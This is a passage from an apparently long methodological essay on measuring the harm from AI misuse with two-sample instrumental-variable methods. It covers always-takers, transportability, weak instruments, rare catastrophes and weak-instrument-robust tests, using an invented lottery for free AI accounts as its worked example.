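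Imbens seems right that a credible estimate for some people is better than none. But the critics' objection is unusually serious for AI misuse, because the people the estimate leaves out may be the most dangerous.

### An attacker who would use AI anyway

Someone might decide to break into a hospital's network with the help of AI. They will use a free account if the lottery gives them one, and otherwise they will buy or borrow an account or download an open-weight model. This person is an always-taker, so X(1) and X(0) are both 1.

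The reduced form multiplies each person's effect by X(1) − X(0), which is 0 for this attacker. The attacker therefore contributes nothing to the estimate, whether AI makes no difference to the attack or turns a certain failure into a shutdown of 50 hospitals. The police may well record the attack, but the attack is equally likely whether or not the attacker wins the lottery, so it cancels out of the comparison.

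In the invented example, always-takers are 10% of the population and cause harm at a rate of 13 per 1,000. If they would cause 3 per 1,000 without AI, their AI use adds one harm for every 1,000 people in the population, the same amount that free accounts add by leading compliers to use AI. If always-takers would cause 13 per 1,000 anyway, their AI use adds no harm. The estimated complier effect is 2 per 1,000 in both cases.

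Deaton, following the economist James Heckman, explains that the complier effect equals the average effect among everyone who takes the treatment only if there are no always-takers or the treatment affects always-takers as much as it affects compliers. The second condition is doubtful because people who expect to gain most from a treatment have the most reason to get it themselves. For example, a fraudster who depends on AI to write in a foreign language will probably pay for it.

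But always-takers could also gain less than compliers. The most determined attackers may be skilled enough to need little help, and in RAND's cyber trial AI helped novices more than participants with technical skills. The complier effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the effect of AI for such attackers.

The attacker does affect the estimate if winning the lottery gives them a better model. Suppose winning leads always-takers to switch from a weak open-weight model to a stronger commercial one, and their rate of harm rises from 13 to 15 per 1,000. The reduced form then rises by 0.2 per 1,000, and the estimate rises from 2 to 2.4 per 1,000. This violates the exclusion restriction, because assignment has changed harm among people whose recorded AI use stayed the same. An analyst could instead define the treatment as using the commercial model. Attackers who switch would then be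 compliers, but for them the estimate would compare the commercial model with the open-weight one rather than with no AI.

Who counts as an always-taker also depends on the instrument, as Swanson and Hernán emphasise. A lottery for free accounts mostly changes what casual users do. If every company suspended its models at once, many determined attackers would also lose access and become compliers, but someone with a capable model saved on their own computer would still be an always-taker.

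Several instruments together could therefore be more informative than one. Imbens makes this argument about California's plans to reduce class sizes, for which the available evidence came from Tennessee, Connecticut and Israel. None of these studies measured the effect in California, but each gave policymakers there reason to revise their expectations. If a lottery, a series of outages and a new safeguard all gave similar estimates of AI's effect, it would be easier to believe that the effect doesn't vary much between kinds of users.

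### Carrying an effect to another population

An analyst might also try to apply an effect estimated in a study's participants to the people the analyst is worried about. Transportability is the set of conditions under which this works. The computer scientists Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl developed selection diagrams to determine whether those conditions hold.

A selection diagram starts as an ordinary causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. Here, arrows run from assignment to AI use, from AI use to harm, and from hidden intent to both AI use and harm. The analyst then adds a marker pointing to each variable that might arise differently in the two populations. Leaving out a marker is a substantive assumption that the variable arises in the same way in both.

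To find out whether the effect of AI use carries over, the analyst deletes every arrow into AI use, because the question is what would happen if someone set AI use from outside. If the recorded traits V block every remaining path from a marker to harm, the effect at each value of V is the same in both populations. The analyst then averages these effects over the traits of the target population:

Effect in the target population = sum over v of ( effect at V = v in the study × share of the target population with V = v )

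The complier effect requires more, because the populations can also differ in who complies.

| What differs between the populations | Example | Does the average effect of AI use carry over? | Does the complier effect carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How assignment leads to AI use | cheaper subscriptions | yes | not in general, because different people comply |
| A recorded trait | age | yes, after reweighting | yes, after reweighting to the target's compliers |
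| Hidden intent | more would-be fraudsters | not in general | not in general |
| How AI use leads to harm | weaker bank security | not in general | not in general |

In 2017, Kara Rudolph and Mark van der Laan studied how to carry instrumental variable results from one site to another. *Transporting stochastic direct and indirect effects to new populations* (Rudolph, Levy and van der Laan, 2019) studies the steps through which an instrument affects an outcome when only one of two sites records that outcome. The sites may differ in people's traits, their chance of assignment and how many take the treatment. But people with the same traits, treatment and intermediate outcomes must have the same average final outcome at both sites. This condition would fail if one site had more would-be fraudsters and their intent was not recorded.

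To carry over a complier effect, we need a valid instrument without defiers in both populations, and the effect among compliers with the same recorded traits must be equal in both. The study must also include compliers with every combination of traits found among the target's compliers. The complier effect in the target population is then a weighted average:

E( first stage given V × complier effect given V ) ÷ E( first stage given V )

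Both averages are taken over the target population, and the first stages are also those of the target population. Suppose novices and skilled people each make up half of the compliers, and the invented effect of 2 per 1,000 is the average of 3 among novices and 1 among skilled people. If only a fifth of the compliers in another country are novices, the effect there is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 per 1,000. The two-sample method can estimate the effect separately for novices and skilled people if both files record skill.

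Clark, Rott and colleagues (2024), in *Transportability of Principal Causal Effects*, replace the exclusion restriction with an assumption called principal ignorability. It has two parts, which apply to people with the same recorded traits:

- Compliers and always-takers have the same average outcome when assigned to treatment.
- Compliers and never-takers have the same average outcome when not assigned.

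The analyst can then use all assigned people who took the treatment to represent treated compliers, and all unassigned people who did not take it to represent untreated compliers. At each value of V, Clark and colleagues weight the difference between these two groups by the share of compliers and by how common that value is in the target population.

They also assume that assignment is randomised, that there are no defiers, and that people with the same recorded traits are equally likely to be compliers in both populations. Compliers with the same traits must also have the same average outcomes in both. The advantage is that these assumptions allow assignment to affect the outcome directly, for example because people know they have been assigned, so the fraud briefing in the earlier example would no longer be a problem in itself.

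Principal ignorability is a poor assumption for AI misuse because it treats a determined attacker as interchangeable with compliers of the same age and occupation. In the invented example, the assigned people who use AI are 100 always-takers and 500 compliers out of every 1,000, and they cause harm at an average rate of 6.3 per 1,000. The rate among unassigned non-users is 3 per 1,000. Assuming principal ignorability would therefore give a complier effect of 3.3 per 1,000 instead of 2. This approach also needs a study that records assignment, use and harm for the same people, so it can't replace the two-sample method when no such study exists.

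### Volunteers in place of attackers

Imbens notes that researchers can run randomised experiments only on volunteers, and that results are harder to generalise in economics than in medicine. A vaccine that prevents infection with a strain of HIV in the United States will probably work against the same strain in Africa, but a school reform that succeeds in England may fail in America because the schools are different. AI misuse is more like the school reform, since it depends on what people want and what is available to them.

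*Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials* (Ung, VanderWeele and Dahabreh, 2024) sets out conditions for applying a trial's average effect to people outside it. The conditions allow taking part to change the outcome, for example because staff keep in regular contact with participants, but not to change how much the treatment helps. They also require that no unrecorded trait influences both participation and the outcome.

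Intent to cause harm violates the condition on unrecorded traits, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to join a supervised trial and is more likely than a volunteer to cause harm. Reweighting volunteers by age or education doesn't fix this, since volunteers of every age and education level may lack that intent.

Skill is easier to adjust for because researchers can measure it. If a trial includes both novices and experts, an analyst can reweight them to match the skill levels of the attackers of interest. A trial that recruits only novices can't be reweighted to represent experts, which matters because some past attackers were highly trained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had people with graduate degrees in its biological weapons programme, and American investigators concluded that a senior biodefence researcher was behind the anthrax letters of 2001.

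Resources can change how much AI helps. Suppose AI raises the success rate on a laboratory task from 20% to 30% in a trial. Outside the trial, people have no laboratory, and only 5% succeed without AI. If AI still adds 10 percentage points, the trial's effect carries over despite the lower starting point. If most people can't act on the AI's advice without equipment, AI might add only 1 point. A well-funded group with better equipment could gain more or less from AI than the trial's participants.

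The treatment may also differ between trial participants and attackers. The Boston biology trial switched off the models' filters, so it may be a good guide to what attackers could do after getting around the filters, but not to what happens when attackers encounter them and give up. Attackers can also retrain an open-weight model for their own purposes, which would be another different treatment. Reweighting the participants can't correct for these differences.

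Two-sample estimates avoid some of these problems because their data on harm come from real offenders with their own motives, skills and equipment. But a first stage estimated in a different sample can still give a misleading picture of how AI affects would-be offenders.

Suppose that in the invented example only 20 of every 1,000 people would consider fraud, and access to AI leads to one extra fraud per 1,000 people. If assignment raises AI use by 50 percentage points among these 20, as it does among volunteers, then 10 of them are compliers, and AI use adds one fraud for every 10 compliers. But if most of the 20 already use AI, assignment might raise their use by only 20 points. Then only 4 are compliers, and AI use adds one fraud for every 4. In that case, using the volunteers' first stage for would-be offenders would greatly understate how much AI use increases fraud among them.

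### Deciding about access

A company that releases a model, or a government that restricts one, controls who has access to it but not who uses it. The relevant effect for its decision is therefore that of access on harm, called the reduced form. In the invented example, giving free accounts to 10 million people adds about 10,000 harms, whether half of those people start using AI or only a tenth do.

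Estimating the reduced form requires only a file that records assignment and harm, and good reason to believe that assignment is unrelated to other causes of harm. It doesn't require a treatment sample, the exclusion restriction, or monotonicity.

Deaton recommends looking at the reduced form directly. Many economists have estimated the effect of foreign aid on growth using a country's population as an instrument, because larger countries receive less aid per person. The method is invalid if population affects growth other than through aid. Even then, we learn something from the fact that large countries grow as fast as small ones with similar investment, education and starting income. Historians and other social scientists can discuss that comparison without accepting population as a valid instrument.

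However, the change in access has to match the decision. The invented lottery compares people who have free accounts with people who can still get AI elsewhere. Deciding whether to release the first capable model requires a comparison with a world where nobody has AI. If always-takers would cause 3 harms per 1,000 without AI, the overall rate in that world would be 3 per 1,000, compared with 5 if everyone had free access. The release would add 2 harms per 1,000 people, twice the lottery's reduced form. If always-takers would cause 13 per 1,000 without AI, the release would add only 1. Determined attackers could therefore strongly affect whether the release is a good idea, even though they don't affect the lottery result.

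The effect of use still helps explain why access had a particular effect. Clark and colleagues describe an American trial of "hotspotting", a programme to improve care for very heavy users of health services. Offering the programme had no apparent effect on how much care patients used, but a later analysis found clear effects among patients who were likely to engage with it. If access to AI had no effect on fraud, policymakers would want to know whether fraudsters had tried the AI and found it useless or had never tried it.

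Differences in compliance can also explain why results differ between places. Clark and colleagues note that applying a trial's effect of assignment to a new population usually assumes that the same mix of people would comply there. Angrist and Hull (2023) use instrumental variables to reconcile the results of cancer screening trials in *IV Methods Reconcile Intention-to-Screen Effects Across Pragmatic Cancer Screening Trials*. According to Imbens, economists prefer instrumental variable estimates to reduced-form estimates partly because they expect the instrumental variable estimates to generalise better to other settings.

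An estimate of the effect of use could help predict how a price change would affect harm. Suppose that AI costs $20 a month in the invented example, and that halving the price would raise use from 10% to 30%. The new users would be people who also respond to free access, so if AI affects them as much as the average complier, harm would rise by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 per 1,000 people. The lottery provides no estimate of how much harm would be prevented by doubling the price to $40, because the people who gave up AI would be always-takers, who already pay $20 for it.

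## Rare harms, weak instruments and what can still be bounded

A two-sample estimate can be too imprecise to guide a decision even when its assumptions are sound. Most of the imprecision usually comes from the outcome sample, because serious harm is rare.

### How many people does it take?

With one instrument, Pacini and Windmeijer give the variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, as:

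Variance of the estimate = ( variance of the reduced form + estimate² × variance of the first stage ) ÷ first stage²

The variance of the reduced form depends on the size of the outcome sample. Suppose an analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting the invented rise from 4 to 5 harms per 1,000 people at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for comparing two rates gives:

People per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( 0.004 × 0.996 + 0.005 × 0.995 ) ÷ 0.001² ≈ 70,000

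With 70,000 assigned and 70,000 unassigned people, the reduced form has a standard error of 0.358 per 1,000. Now suppose the first stage comes from a trial of only 150 people, half of them assigned. Its standard error is the square root of (0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 75 + 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 75), or 0.066. Putting both into the formula gives:

Standard error = √( 0.358² + 2² × 0.066² ) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 0.76 per 1,000

If the analyst knew the first stage exactly, the standard error would be 0.358 ÷ 0.5, or 0.72. Estimating the first stage from a trial about as small as the Boston biology trial therefore adds very little uncertainty. The 95% interval for the complier effect runs from 0.5 to 3.5 per 1,000, and even a first-stage trial of a million people would barely narrow it.

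The trial matters more when the outcome sample is very large. Adding people to the police file can't bring the standard error below 2 × 0.066 ÷ 0.5, or about 0.27 per 1,000. Lowering that limit requires measuring AI use in more people.

A smaller first stage requires a larger outcome sample. If assignment raised AI use by 25 percentage points instead of 50, the same complier effect would raise harm by only 0.5 per 1,000, and the outcome sample would need about 266,000 people per group. *A review of instrumental variable estimators for Mendelian randomization* (Burgess, Small and Thompson, 2015) gives a rule of thumb that the required sample size is the size a conventional analysis would need, divided by the share of variation in the treatment that the instrument explains. In the 50-point example, assignment explains about 27% of the variation in AI use, so removing the bias in a simple comparison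 of users with non-users takes 3.6 times as many people as the comparison itself.

All these figures assume that access varies from person to person. When a whole country loses access on one date, even data on millions of people provide little more than one comparison.

### Harm that has never happened

At rates of 4 and 5 harms per thousand people, two groups of 70,000 would commit about 280 and 350 harms, or 630 in total. An analyst needs roughly that many harms to detect a 25% increase, whatever the harm is. If the rates were 4 and 5 per million, each group would need about 70 million people.

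For a catastrophe that has never occurred, such as a pandemic someone starts deliberately with AI's help, the observed rate is zero in both groups. The estimated reduced form is therefore zero, and standard software would also report a standard error of zero, as if we were certain there was no effect.

A better calculation uses the probability of seeing no catastrophes. If catastrophes happened at random and averaged three a year, about 5% of years would have none. One year without a catastrophe therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above three a year. Ten such years rule out rates above about one every three years. Collecting more records from the same years doesn't help, because the count of zero already covers the whole world.

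A single catastrophe would also be weak evidence that AI increases the risk. If half the population had access to AI, there would be a 50% chance that someone in that half caused the catastrophe even if AI had no effect. Reaching the usual standard of statistical significance would take six catastrophes, all caused by people with access. Estimates of catastrophic risk therefore have to rely on surrogates, either smaller harms or intermediate steps such as task completion, and these require extra assumptions.

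### Why weak instruments make harm look smaller

An instrument is weak if its effect on the treatment is small compared with the standard error of that effect. With several weak instruments, a two-sample estimate tends to be too close to zero. A one-sample estimate is biased instead towards the misleading estimate we would get by comparing users with non-users.

Suppose that by chance a few more people with criminal intent are assigned than unassigned. In a single file, this imbalance raises both AI use and harm among the assigned, so the ratio partly reflects intent. With two files, a chance imbalance in the survey doesn't carry over to the police records, which cover other people. The survey's chance errors add noise to predicted AI use, and that noise flattens the slope, as it did when an analyst copied random survey answers into the police file.

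Angrist and Krueger (1995) described this bias towards zero in *Split Sample Instrumental Variables*, where they randomly split one dataset in half and estimated each stage in a different half. Burgess, Davies and Thompson (2016) measured it in *Bias due to participant overlap in two‐sample Mendelian randomization*, using simulations with 20 instruments and a true effect of 0.2. The F-statistic in the table measures the instruments' strength, and the ranges cover three levels of confounding.

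| Average F-statistic | Two separate samples | Half of the people in both | One sample | Ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 0.156–0.161 | 0.211–0.287 | 0.266–0.415 | 0.498–1.193 |
| 8.5 | 0.176–0.179 | 0.206–0.242 | 0.232–0.309 | 0.495–1.185 |

The bias changes roughly linearly with the overlap between the samples, so an analyst should check whether survey respondents also appear in the police file.

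When the true effect was zero, the two-sample estimates averaged about zero, while one-sample estimates with the weakest instruments averaged 0.066 to 0.215. Burgess and colleagues therefore call the two-sample bias "conservative", since it doesn't create false findings. That description makes sense when the worse mistake is to report a false cause of disease. For AI misuse, the worse mistake may be to miss a real increase in harm, which a bias towards zero makes more likely. A company may be wrongly reassured by an estimate that is small only because the instruments are weak.

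Tse (2026), in *Comparing Two-Sample IV Estimators under Weak Instruments*, gives an approximation for the size of the bias with many instruments:

Average estimate ≈ true effect ÷ ( 1 + 1 ÷ κ )

Here κ is the instruments' average strength, roughly the expected F-statistic minus one. For an F-statistic of 4.4, the formula gives 0.155, close to the simulated values of 0.156 to 0.161.

The bias can be far worse. Tse simulated 200,000 instruments, only 0.2% of which had any effect on the treatment. The true effect was 0.2, but the average estimates ranged from 0.002 to 0.018, and none of the 95% intervals contained the true value. In the two settings with the strongest instruments, every simulated dataset gave a statistically significant result, so an analyst would have correctly concluded that there was an effect but underestimated it more than tenfold.

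A study of AI is unlikely to have 200,000 instruments, but it could have several thousand if it treated each outage as a separate instrument. It would be safer to combine the outages into a single variable, such as the number of major AI services down in a given hour. Burgess and colleagues recommend combining instruments in their review, provided that the weights used to combine them don't come from the data under analysis. Another option is to estimate the noise in the denominator and subtract it. Tse finds that this debiased estimator tolerates much weaker instruments but has a larger variance when there are many of them.

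A single instrument behaves differently. In the invented example, the estimated first stage could easily be 0.434 or 0.566 instead of 0.5. Dividing a reduced form of 1 by these gives 2.30 and 1.77, which average 2.04, slightly above the correct value of 2. An approximation by Kasenally and colleagues also implies a bias of about 2% away from zero here. Strictly speaking, the ratio has no finite average, because the estimated first stage could be almost zero. But in the simulations that Burgess and colleagues review, its median is close to the truth even at an expected F-statistic of about 5. With one lottery, then, the main danger is an interval too wide to be useful.

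### Measuring strength and allowing for weakness

With one instrument, the first-stage F-statistic is the first-stage estimate divided by its standard error, squared. In the 150-person trial, that is (0.5 ÷ 0.066)², or about 57, well above the traditional threshold of 10. Kasenally and colleagues show that the usual tables of critical values also work with two similar samples and equally scattered data, although the values then bound the bias as a share of the true effect.

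An F-statistic threshold can give false confidence because the statistic varies considerably between datasets and depends on how the analyst treats people who share the same access. In Marshall's study of education and voting, the ordinary F-statistic was about 41. When Kasenally and colleagues allowed for similarities among people from the same state, it fell to about 8.5, only slightly above critical values of 6.4 to 6.9. A study in which AI access varied by region would need the same adjustment. A high F-statistic in a trial is no evidence that assignment changes AI use as much among the public.

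Instead of deciding whether an instrument is strong enough, an analyst can use a method that works at any strength. The Anderson-Rubin test, which dates from 1949, avoids dividing by the first stage. Choi, Gu and Shen (2017), in *Weak‐instrument robust inference for two‐sample instrumental variables regression*, extended such methods to two samples. Wang and Kang (2019), in *Weak-Instrument Robust Tests in Two-Sample Summary-Data Mendelian Randomization*, adapted them to summary statistics. With one instrument, the test of whether the complier effect could equal some value b uses:

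AR(b) = ( reduced form − b × first stage )² ÷ ( variance of the reduced form + b² × variance of the first stage )

If b is the true effect, the expression in the first brackets should differ from zero only by chance. The analyst rejects b at the 5% level when AR(b) is above 3.84, and the values not rejected form a 95% confidence set. In the invented example, the set runs from 0.6 to 3.7 per 1,000, close to the ordinary interval of 0.5 to 3.5.

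The ordinary interval and the Anderson-Rubin set disagree when the first stage is weak. Suppose that assignment raised AI use in the trial only from 60% to 70%, which gives an F-statistic of 1.7, while harm still rose from 4 to 5 per 1,000. The estimate is 10 per 1,000, and the ordinary interval runs from −6.7 to 26.7. Because that interval includes zero, AI might appear to have no effect. The Anderson-Rubin set contains every value above 2.2 and also every value below −17.5, because the data don't rule out that assignment lowers AI use. If there are no defiers, the analyst can discard the negative values and conclude that AI use adds at least 2.2 harms per 1,000 compliers. The test gives no upper limit because the trial estimates the increase in AI use too imprecisely, even though it clearly shows that assignment raises harm.

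Wang and Kang simulated 100 instruments with F-statistics from about 1 to 25. Their tests rejected the true effect at the intended rate throughout, while most existing methods rejected it too often when it was far from zero. The Anderson-Rubin test tends to lose power with many instruments because its degrees of freedom grow with their number (*A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression*, 2025). The related conditional likelihood ratio test was the most powerful in Wang and Kang's simulations. *Two-sample instrumental-variables regression with potentially weak instruments* (Choi and Shen, 2019) provides a Stata command that computes robust two-sample tests and confidence sets.

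### Do several instruments agree?

Kasenally and colleagues measured the false alarm rate of their overidentification test on 10,000 simulated datasets, each with 500 people in the outcome sample and 1,000 in the treatment sample. Every instrument was valid, so a test at the 5% level should have raised a false alarm in 5% of them.

| Simulated data | Standard test | Robust test |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scatter for everyone | 5.1% | 5.2% |
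| Unequal scatter | 13.7% | 5.3% |

A study of AI misuse needs the robust test because the variance of a yes-or-no variable depends on its average. In the invented example, the variance of harm is about 25% higher among assigned people, and the variance of AI use is more than twice as high.

A test that rarely raises false alarms can still miss real problems. Suppose two separate lotteries, each with 70,000 people per group and its own 150-person trial, gave estimates of 1 and 3 harms per 1,000 users. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the test would not reject the hypothesis that the two effects are equal. Burgess and colleagues warn in their review that these tests often have low power and that passing one is poor evidence that the instruments are valid.

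With a single instrument, there are no other estimates to compare, and collecting more data doesn't help. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) makes this point about violations of the exclusion restriction, which bias the estimate by the same amount at any sample size. In the earlier fraud briefing example, the estimate was 2 per 1,000 but the true effect of AI use was 1 per 1,000. With a known first stage, the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 3.4 with 70,000 people per group, but with 7 million per group it narrows to about 1.9 to 2.1 and no longer includes the true effect.

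### What the harm records show on their own

An analyst may have good records of assignment and harm but no trial or survey of a similar population. The reduced form is still informative because it equals the share of compliers times the complier effect.

If the instrument is valid and relevant and there are no defiers, the complier effect is zero if and only if the reduced form is zero. Testing for an effect therefore requires no data on AI use, as Sheehan and Didelez (2019) note in *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation*. The Anderson-Rubin formula shows this too, because both terms from the treatment sample vanish when b is zero.

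The share of compliers can't exceed 100%, so the complier effect must be at least as large as the reduced form. In the invented example, the reduced form is 1 harm per 1,000, so the estimate implies that AI use adds at least 1 harm per 1,000 compliers. The 95% interval for the reduced form runs from 0.3 to 1.7 per 1,000, which lowers that minimum to 0.3.

Sheehan and Didelez caution that the effect of assignment is a conservative guide to the complier effect in placebo-controlled trials but not necessarily in others. A lottery for AI access can't be placebo-controlled, because there is no placebo chatbot to give the losers. If winning changes people's behaviour even when they don't use the AI, the exclusion restriction fails, and the effect of assignment can no longer be taken as a minimum for the complier effect.

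*Causal null hypotheses of sustained treatment strategies* (Swanson, Labrecque and Hernán, 2018) explains that, if the instrument is valid, a non-zero reduced form is enough to conclude that AI use changes harm for at least one person. If people start and stop using AI over time, it doesn't show when their use mattered. A zero reduced form doesn't rule out an effect. AI might add 4 harms per 1,000 among half of the compliers and prevent 4 per 1,000 among the other half, or it might affect only always-takers.

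The minimum extends to the whole population under the stronger assumption that AI use never makes anyone less harmful. Switching everyone from no AI to AI would then add at least as much harm as the reduced form, 1 per 1,000 in the example, because compliers alone account for that amount and always-takers and never-takers cannot reduce it. The assumption is debatable, since AI might help some would-be fraudsters find honest work.

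### How much the unknown share matters

An analyst who doesn't trust any available first stage can report the result for every plausible share of compliers. The table does this for the invented example with 70,000 people per group. The last column shows how large an effect the data would still allow if both groups had committed harm at a rate of 4 per 1,000, which would make the estimated reduced form zero.

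| Share of compliers | Complier effect per 1,000 | 95% interval | Upper limit if the estimate were zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3.0 to 17.0 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 5 | 1.5 to 8.5 | 3.3 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 1.0 to 5.7 | 2.2 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 0.7 to 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.6 to 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 0.5 to 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 0.4 to 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.3 to 1.7 | 0.7 |

Every row has the same number of harms, but the rows differ in how many additional AI users were responsible for them, and therefore in how dangerous AI use is for each of those users.

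The last column shows how large an effect is still compatible with an estimate of zero, and so how reassuring a null result is. If half of the public are compliers, an estimate of zero rules out effects above 1.3 per 1,000. If only a tenth are, the effect could be as large as 6.6 per 1,000, which would more than double the compliers' rate of harm if their baseline was 4 per 1,000.

Even a rough figure for overall AI use can eliminate some rows, and the survey it comes from doesn't have to record who was assigned. Suppose half of the public are assigned and a national survey finds that 30% of people don't use AI. All unassigned compliers are non-users, so they make up at most 30% of the public. Since they are half of the compliers, the share of compliers is at most 60%, and the complier effect is at least 1.7 per 1,000.

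### A small linking survey

The survey of the outcome population suggested earlier would fill the gap more directly by linking people's assignment to their AI use. In Burgess and colleagues' simulations of a similar design in medicine, measuring the treatment in only 10% of participants could retain 90% of the statistical power. This is possible because the instrument usually affects the treatment much more strongly than it affects the outcome.

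Suppose the survey finds that assignment raises the public's AI use from 60% to 80%, so that the estimated effect is 5 per 1,000. Using the Anderson-Rubin method, the confidence set depends on the size of the survey as follows:

| What the analyst knows about compliers | 95% range for the complier effect per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Share is between 10% and 100% | 0.3 to 17.0 |
| Survey of 200 people | 1.4 to 14.8 |
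| Survey of 1,000 people | 1.5 to 9.4 |
| Share is exactly 20% | 1.5 to 8.5 |

A survey of 1,000 people would therefore provide most of the precision that a larger survey could. Narrowing the range further would take more harm records. The survey also wouldn't correct for a violation of the exclusion restriction or provide any information about the effect on always-takers.

If AI leads people to commit fraud, surveying convicted fraudsters instead would distort the relationship between assignment and AI use, because the people AI affected are over-represented among them. Medical researchers face the same problem and usually estimate the first stage only among people without the disease, which works well when the disease is rare. At 4 or 5 harms per 1,000 people, leaving offenders out of the survey would hardly change the result.

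False answers are harder to deal with. If a fifth of AI users in both groups deny using it, the measured first stage falls from 20 to 16 percentage points and the estimate rises from 5 to 6.3 per 1,000. If only unassigned people hide their use, the measured first stage is too large and the estimate is too low, as happens when controls secretly use AI in a trial. Interviewers could reduce the problem by promising confidentiality and asking about each AI system separately. Usage logs from respondents who agreed to share them would provide a check on the other respondents' answers.
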